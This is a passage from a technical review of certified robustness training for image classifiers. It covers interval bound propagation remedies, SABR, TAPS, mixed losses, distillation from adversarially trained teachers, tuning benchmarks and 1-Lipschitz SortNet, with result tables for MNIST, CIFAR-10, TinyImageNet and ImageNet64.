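Suppose the centres add up to 3 for the active neurons and −12 for the inactive ones. Then p is 0.25, and that part of the penalty is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. It would be zero for any p from 0.5 to 2. The penalty balances these totals, not the numbers of neurons, so a few strongly active neurons can offset many slightly inactive ones. This is consistent with the trained network in the table above, where 76% of neurons are still inactive.

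The training loss is the certified loss plus λ times the sum of the two penalties. The weight λ falls from λ₀ to zero as the radius grows, so the final phase uses the certified loss alone. Shi and colleagues use λ₀ = 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, values of λ₀ between 0.1 and 2 gave average verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, so the exact value matters little.

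### What each remedy adds

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 with different combinations of the remedies. The table shows the average verified error over five runs. The radius rises over 20 epochs in the shorter schedule and 80 in the longer one.

| Remedies in use | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Normalisation of convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
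| Full normalisation | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| Full normalisation and initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| Full normalisation, initialisation and width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| Full normalisation, initialisation and balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| Full normalisation and both penalties | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| Everything | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Over 160 epochs, the full set lowers verified error by 3.85 points. Normalising the hidden layer, which has a fan-in of 32,768, accounts for 2.2 of those points. Normalising only the convolutions, as an earlier version of CNN-7 did, hardly helps in the long schedule and makes results worse in the short one.

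Adding the initialisation alone raises the 160-epoch error from 67.01% to 67.63%, but adding it when both penalties are in use lowers the error from 66.34% to 65.58%. Both differences are probably real, since each result comes from five runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The penalties in turn need normalisation. Without it, the initialisation and both penalties gave 69.91% in the normalisation experiment above, no better than using none of the remedies.

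The first row is the most relevant to the learning rate. Its networks started from PyTorch's default weights, with large gains, no normalisation and no penalties, and trained with Adam at 0.0005 and gradient clipping. The standard deviation over the five runs was 0.28 points in the long schedule and 0.18 in the short one, so none of the runs diverged or collapsed. For CNN-7, then, gradually increasing the radius is enough for stable training at an ordinary learning rate, although the three remedies improved the result.

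### Residual networks and training cost

Shi and colleagues also tested two residual architectures: Wide-ResNet, which has many channels per layer, and ResNeXt, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups. Every network in the next table has full normalisation. Each cell gives the verified error with plain IBP, then with the initialisation and penalties added.

| Dataset and radius | CNN-7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
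|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 12.03% → 11.03% | 12.93% → 11.76% | 15.36% → 13.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.01% → 65.58% | 67.45% → 65.91% | 68.28% → 66.91% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 82.84% → 82.36% | 83.17% → 82.75% | 87.10% → 85.78% |

All nine results improve, although the TinyImageNet runs were not repeated. Even with the remedies, CNN-7 is still the best network on every dataset, ahead of the residual architectures. At other radii, CNN-7's verified error on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.75% to 47.15% at 2/255 and from 76.36% to 75.52% at 16/255.

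The remedies add little computation. On one GPU, training CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs took an estimated 2.6 hours with the remedies, 2.4 hours with plain IBP, and 3.0 hours with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. The 2,000-epoch recipe by Kaidi Xu and others took about 58 GPU-hours, 22 times as long as training with the remedies, and reached a verified error of 66.62%, compared with an average of 65.58% for Shi's group.

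Most of this saving comes from the shorter schedule and does not require all three remedies. Plain IBP with full normalisation reached 67.01% in 160 epochs, almost the same as the 66.94% Zhang and colleagues got from 3,200 epochs of CROWN-IBP. The networks differ slightly, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the very long schedules were partly unnecessary.

### Where the remedies help less

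The tightness of the bounds does not depend on the scale of the weights, so the initialisation cannot improve it, and any gain has to come from training.

Shi and colleagues argue that the initialisation matters more in deeper networks because the intervals explode more severely there. As evidence, they show that it lowered the verified error on the training images for a ResNeXt with six residual blocks on TinyImageNet, especially in the early epochs. Their table of results for different architectures partly supports the argument. On TinyImageNet, the initialisation and penalties together lower the verified error of ResNeXt by 1.3 points and that of CNN-7 by only 0.5. On CIFAR-10, where ResNeXt has just three blocks, the two networks improve by about the same amount. The comparisons in the table include the penalties, so they do not measure the effect of the initialisation alone.

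With CROWN-IBP, normalisation lowered verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 68.02% to 66.93% without loss fusion and from 76.11% to 68.8% with it. Adding the initialisation or the penalties made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues give two likely reasons. CROWN-IBP already has tighter bounds, and its linear bounds are exact for neurons that are always on as well as for those always off. Training therefore favours switched-off neurons less, and about 19% of the neurons were always on even without the balance penalty.

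### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

All three remedies are still standard. Mao and colleagues applied them to every IBP-based method in the 2025 version of their benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in 2026 and report that all recent work uses the initialisation. They put batch normalisation before every ReLU and chose λ₀ between 0 and 1 by automated search.

The search chose a positive λ₀ in 33 of the 35 published configurations, mostly between 0.1 and 0.9. The exceptions are one CROWN-IBP configuration for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and one IBP configuration for TinyImageNet. For CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found that a smaller weight than in earlier work gave strictly better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. All their networks had the initialisation and batch normalisation, so the search cannot show whether those two are still necessary.

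Some certified training does without them. *BernBRS* (2026) describes networks that use learned polynomials in place of ReLUs and have no batch normalisation. Before training, the method rescales each layer so that the values entering the activation have a standard deviation of 1.5 over 2,000 training images. This sets the size of the signal, whereas the gain-1 initialisation sets the interval widths. Training uses AdamW with an ordinary peak learning rate of 0.001.

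*BernBRS* adjusts the radius according to certified accuracy rather than on a fixed schedule. The radius starts at a tenth of the target, grows by 25% after each epoch in which certified accuracy is at least 80%, and otherwise shrinks by 20%, down to a minimum of a hundredth of the target. Reaching the target takes at least 11 increases in 40 epochs. If certified accuracy never reaches 80%, the radius falls to its minimum within 11 epochs. This is likely on CIFAR-10, where fully connected networks usually classify far fewer than 80% of ordinary images correctly. *BernBRS* also measures certified accuracy on 2,000 of the test images to set the radius, so results on the full test set are not independent of training.

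## Training on smaller regions or mixed losses, and the scale reached

Good starting weights, normalisation and warm-up penalties shorten IBP training, but the final phase still minimises the full interval loss, which greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Newer methods give the intervals less influence on training and rely more on adversarial examples. At small perturbation radii, this raises both ordinary and certified accuracy. However, a low training loss no longer proves robustness, so these methods need a slow verifier after training.

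The cross-entropy loss is ℓ(d), where d lists each wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit. Adversarial training minimises ℓ($d_{\text{adv}}$), where $d_{\text{adv}}$ contains these differences for an adversarial image. IBP training minimises ℓ($d_{\text{IBP}}$), where $d_{\text{IBP}}$ contains IBP's upper bounds on the differences over the whole input box.

### A small box around an adversarial example

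Mark Müller and others introduced SABR in 2023. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out its steps. An attack first finds an adversarial image x_adv in the input box. The method then moves this image inwards, just far enough that a smaller box of radius λε around it fits inside the original box. The relative size λ is a setting between 0 and 1. IBP runs on the small box only:

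$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ell\big(d_{\text{IBP}}(x_\lambda,\ \lambda\epsilon)\big), \qquad x_\lambda = \text{clip}\big(x_{\text{adv}},\; x-(1-\lambda)\epsilon,\; x+(1-\lambda)\epsilon\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the attack raises the pixel to 0.6. With λ = 0.2, the centre moves back to 0.58, and the pixel's interval is [0.56, 0.60] instead of [0.4, 0.6].

Interval widths are proportional to the starting radius, so at the start of training a small box multiplies all of them by λ. The minimum length of the gradient scales by the same factor, because it is proportional to the worst-case logit difference. The table applies this to two earlier full-radius examples: CNN-7 with default weights and no normalisation, and the chain of six layers with a gain of 6.

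| Relative size λ | Width of CNN-7's logit intervals | Minimum gradient length in CNN-7 | Learning-rate limit in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain IBP) | 108,000 | 59,000 | 0.0003 |
| 0.7 | 76,000 | 41,000 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 5,900 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 1,100 | 590 | 0.03 |

The limit on the learning rate applies only to plain gradient descent, but a small box also helps Adam by improving the direction of the gradient. With a small box, the logit differences depend more on the adversarial image at the centre and less on the width of the intervals, so the gradient does more to separate the classes.

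But λ shrinks the intervals only once, at the input, while the widening compounds with every layer. If each layer widens the intervals sixfold, λ = 0.01 offsets the widening from only about two and a half extra layers. SABR therefore still raises the radius gradually from zero.

SABR can also use what Kaulen and colleagues describe as ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the bounds by a constant c below 1 before every activation. The shrinkage therefore compounds across layers. With c = 0.8, for example, CNN-7's six ReLU layers would narrow the intervals to about 26% of their normal width. The resulting bounds are not valid even for the small box.

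### Splitting the network or mixing the losses

TAPS, which Yuhao Mao and others introduced in 2023, splits the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. IBP computes a box [l, u] for the outputs of f₁, and an attack then searches this box for the values that f₂ handles worst. In outline, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = L\big(f_2(z_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big), \qquad z_{\text{adv}} \in [l, u]$$

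The box is too large, but the attack can miss its worst point, so the two errors partly offset each other. TAPS also passes the gradient from the attack back to the bounds l and u, so it also trains f₁. Only the layers in f₁ widen the intervals. If the split came after CNN-7's last convolution, for example, the loss would avoid the roughly 256-fold widening that the hidden layer and classifier cause with default weights. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

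IBP-R, from 2022, minimises the adversarial loss and uses the intervals only for a penalty:

$$L_{\text{IBP-R}} = \ell(d_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{neurons}} \max(0,u)\,\max(0,-l)$$

Here l and u are a neuron's limits before the ReLU, and γ also absorbs a factor for the batch size. Each term is twice the area of the triangle that linear verifiers draw around an unstable ReLU, so the penalty favours networks that such verifiers can handle. The interval [−0.1, 0.3] adds 0.03, while [5, 9] adds nothing, however wide it is, because its neuron is always on. For intervals centred on zero, the penalty grows with the square of the width, like the one from Morawiecki's group. (De Palma prints the product with the opposite sign, which would reward unstable neurons and is presumably a slip.)

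CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, both from 2024, mix the adversarial and interval terms with a weight α. CC-IBP mixes the logit differences and then computes the loss, whereas MTL-IBP mixes the losses:

$$L_{\text{CC-IBP}} = \ell\big((1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, d_{\text{IBP}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(d_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\ell(d_{\text{IBP}})$$

Both losses equal the adversarial training loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and they increase continuously with α in between. De Palma's group calls such losses expressive. SABR's loss has the same property, with λ in place of α, but IBP-R's does not.

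For the same α, MTL-IBP's loss is never lower than CC-IBP's, because ℓ is convex, and it can be much higher. For example, suppose there are two classes, the adversarial logit difference is −5, the IBP bound on it is 100, and α = 0.01. CC-IBP mixes the two values into −3.95, which gives a loss of 0.02. MTL-IBP's loss is about 1.0, nearly all of it from the IBP term, and its gradient with respect to the IBP bound is about 50 times larger. In CC-IBP, a large margin on the adversarial image can therefore keep the loss low even when the interval is very wide.

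This may be why MTL-IBP uses smaller weights at small radii. The next table shows De Palma's settings for training without a teacher.

| Method | Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | λ | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.004 |
| CC-IBP | α | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| MTL-IBP | α | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| IBP-R | γ | 0.0002 | – | 0.00001 |

At small radii, the intervals have very little influence. SABR's box for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a radius of 0.02/255, a fiftieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. At 8/255, the interval terms keep at least half of their full weight. All these runs used Adam at an ordinary learning rate.

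### Proofs from a slower verifier

Unlike plain IBP's loss, the newer losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so even a very low value does not prove robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even with λ = 0.7, SABR's box holds only 0.7³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷⁶ of the full input box's volume. In MTL-IBP with α = 0.004, an interval loss of 100 adds only 0.4 to the total.

The adversarial term is not always a lower bound either. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma runs the attack over a box 2.1 times as wide as the test box, which puts more emphasis on the adversarial loss.

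The proof therefore has to come after training, usually from a branch-and-bound verifier. The verifier starts with linear bounds like those in CROWN. If these are too loose to prove the property, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

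At small radii, much of the reported progress depends on branch-and-bound verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. CROWN certified 50.09% of the test images for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR, fewer than the 53.21% for plain IBP and 53.97% for CROWN-IBP. The original MTL-IBP and SABR papers had reported 63.24% and 62.84% with branch-and-bound. At 8/255, branch-and-bound adds much less. CROWN alone certified 32.33% for MTL-IBP and 34.47% for SABR, compared with published figures of 35.44% and 35.13%.

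Branch-and-bound is also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify ten MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for eleven SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the ranking of the networks almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs. De Palma adds that such verifiers are too slow to check individual inputs in real time.

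### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones and resist attacks better, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. In two methods from 2026, a certified student network learns to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture, which is a form of knowledge distillation.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that compares the two networks' features, meaning the values that enter the last layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the original image. The student's interval for that feature, [hᵢ⁻, hᵢ⁺], is a mixture of its value on the adversarial image and its IBP interval, with the same α as in CC-IBP. The loss is

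$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_i \max\big\{(h_i^- - t_i)^2,\; (h_i^+ - t_i)^2\big\}$$

The extra term is small only if both ends of the interval lie close to the teacher's value, so it also discourages wide intervals. The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features, or about 0.01 for the 512 features CNN-7 usually has.

De Palma trained CC-IBP and CC-Dist six times each with the same code, and the table gives the average accuracies. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with the images reduced to 64×64 pixels.

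| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP, ordinary | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, ordinary | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Distillation improves every figure, but the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the noise. Adding distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised ordinary accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points at the small radii. At 8/255, it brought no significant improvement to SABR or MTL-IBP, and De Palma did not test it with IBP-R.

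The student is less accurate than its teacher, but a verifier can certify it on far more images. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher had an ordinary accuracy of 88.23%, and the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Its student had an ordinary accuracy of 81.55%, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same images. A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher was almost four points more accurate than the CNN-7 teacher, but its student had lower ordinary and certified accuracy. The residual teacher had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger teachers can help.

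*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents a simpler method, AD-CERT. The student's class probabilities on the adversarial image, $P_s$, should match the teacher's on the original image, $P_t$, while the ordinary IBP loss controls the intervals:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\ell(d_{\text{IBP}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match, so the student has a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 90% and another 5%, the student's logits for the two should differ by ln 18 ≈ 2.9. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling as the logit differences grow, without limit. A finite target may also keep the intervals narrower, because a network can enlarge its logit differences by increasing its weights, which also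 widens the intervals.

Training the student on adversarial images is essential. In a CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255 without interval loss, the teacher classified 72.41% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The student reached 30.72% when it was trained to match the teacher only on original images, and 73.62% when it was trained to match the teacher on adversarial images.

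The paper's abstract reports that AD-CERT improves certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over feature-space distillation. This is the gap between AD-CERT's 65.20% and CC-Dist's 59.80% when both are run in the same code, again on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43%, so the new implementation scored more than four points lower. It used settings chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher. Another difference may be that De Palma computes the batch normalisation statistics from adversarial images. In each paper's main results, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% and CC-Dist 64.60%, while CC-Dist has the higher ordinary accuracy, at 81.55% against 79.21%.

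### Better methods or better tuning

Such comparisons depend heavily on how carefully each group tunes each method. *CTBENCH*, an early attempt to fix this, puts the methods into one library and tunes each by grid search, with up to 250 settings. Kaulen and colleagues object that it selects for certified accuracy alone, which sometimes lowers ordinary accuracy considerably.

They instead compare Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network from that method is at least as good on both ordinary and certified accuracy and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search of 300 trials, split into three runs. They measured certified accuracy in every trial with fast verifiers and used a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose the next settings. They then used branch-and-bound to check only the networks on the resulting front, leaving out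 near-duplicates.

The following table shows ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. For Kaulen and colleagues, it gives the network they selected for comparison with *CTBENCH*.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier paper | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
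| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
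| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.5 points higher than plain IBP's when both are tuned equally thoroughly, and its ordinary accuracy is much higher. At 8/255, the methods differ by about a point in certified accuracy, and the main gains since the earlier papers are in the older methods' ordinary accuracy.

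On TinyImageNet, tuning accounts for much of the apparent progress. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP certified 6.8 points more than SABR. Another SABR network from the new search, with an ordinary accuracy of 40.61%, certified 28.86%, which reduces the gap to 1.8 points without any change to SABR itself. An earlier evaluation had already reached 25.85% with SABR, so not all of the improvement was new.

Tuning also rivals distillation. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reaches 40.06% ordinary accuracy and 28.19% certified accuracy. The tuned MTL-IBP network certifies 2.5 points more at almost the same ordinary accuracy, without a teacher. CC-Dist, with 43.78% ordinary and 27.88% certified accuracy, still beats the tuned SABR network on both measures. De Palma's comparison within one codebase is good evidence that distillation helps, but nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly.

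Part of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss that Gowal's group used. Later recipes had dropped this shift, but keeping it gave better results in the search.

The search ranked networks with a fast verifier, whose rankings sometimes differ from those of the slower branch-and-bound verifier. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.76 across the fronts but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the search could have discarded networks that branch-and-bound would have ranked higher. It also trained each network only once, so lucky runs are more likely to end up on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the selected runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a point. They treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant, including most of the gaps at 8/255.

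Most groups in this field, including Kaulen's and De Palma's, choose their settings on the same images they use for the final test. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, and the group concludes that published results substantially overstate how well these networks generalise. Some of the drop may instead come from having fewer training images, unless the final networks were retrained on the full set.

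### The largest datasets and deepest networks

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with ten layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on ImageNet64. They reported an ordinary accuracy of 15.96% and a certified accuracy of 6.13% at a radius of 1/255. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

According to De Palma, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion raised certified accuracy to 8.73% in 2020, SABR later reached 12.39%, and the best of the mixed losses reached 13.30% in 2024. CC-Dist now reaches 13.96%, with an ordinary accuracy of 28.17%, compared with 40.30% for an adversarially trained CNN-7 on the same images. Certified accuracy has more than doubled in eight years, but the guarantee still covers only about one image in seven, for changes of a single brightness step per colour value. Training a CC-Dist network on ImageNet64 took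 about four days on one graphics card, and verifying it took about twelve.

The table below compares strong current results for ReLU networks with those of SortNet, which uses a different architecture. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | ReLU network | Accuracies | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
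| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 98.52 / 94.00 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.75 / 30.67 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17 / 13.96 | 14.79 / 9.54 |

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, well-tuned plain IBP performs about as well as the newest methods. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

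All the ReLU networks in the table are versions of CNN-7. The datasets have grown since 2018, but the networks have hardly become deeper. When Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best fronts consisted mostly of wide and standard CNN-7 networks, with an occasional five-layer one. The nine-layer version did not stand out for any method. The comparison used a verification limit of 300 seconds, which may have favoured smaller networks. The result agrees with the earlier depth experiment, in which certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers.

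Deeper networks can train stably. De Palma trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With CC-Dist, its ordinary accuracy was 74.01%, and CROWN certified 53.63%. A published CNN-7 trained with MTL-IBP had an ordinary accuracy of 80.11%, and CROWN certified 51.35%. The training methods differ, but there is no sign that the extra layers helped. De Palma could not check the deeper network with branch-and-bound because his verifier did not support its architecture.

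Eighteen layers is shallow compared with modern image models, which often have 50 or more. The main experiments in the three 2026 studies also include no transformers, the architecture behind large language models, so they provide no evidence that IBP-based training is stable in transformers or in networks with 50 or more layers. De Palma expects that applying certified training to language would bring further problems specific to text.

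### Networks that cannot widen the box

SortNet, from 2022, avoids the growth of intervals by design. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no logit changes by more than ε. The difference between two logits then changes by at most 2ε, so a prediction is safe whenever the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, or about 0.063 at ε = 8/255.

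If no layer can increase the largest change in its inputs, neither can the whole network, so the bound on the logits does not grow with depth. The proof takes very little computation, since it needs only an ordinary forward pass and a comparison of the logits.

A ReLU network could meet the same condition if the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights added up to at most 1. IBP's radii would then never grow either, by the interval rule. But this would severely limit what the network can compute, so SortNet replaces the usual affine and ReLU layers with specialised ones.

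For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT and has higher ordinary accuracy. At 2/255 it certifies eight points less, and on TinyImageNet more than twelve points less than the tuned MTL-IBP network. SortNet probably does worse at small radii because the Lipschitz condition is equally strict at every radius, whereas SABR and the mixed losses can relax their interval terms when the radius is small.

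De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, which would explain why neither distillation nor better tuning has closed the gap there. He suggests distilling adversarially trained teachers into 1-Lipschitz students, but leaves this to future work.
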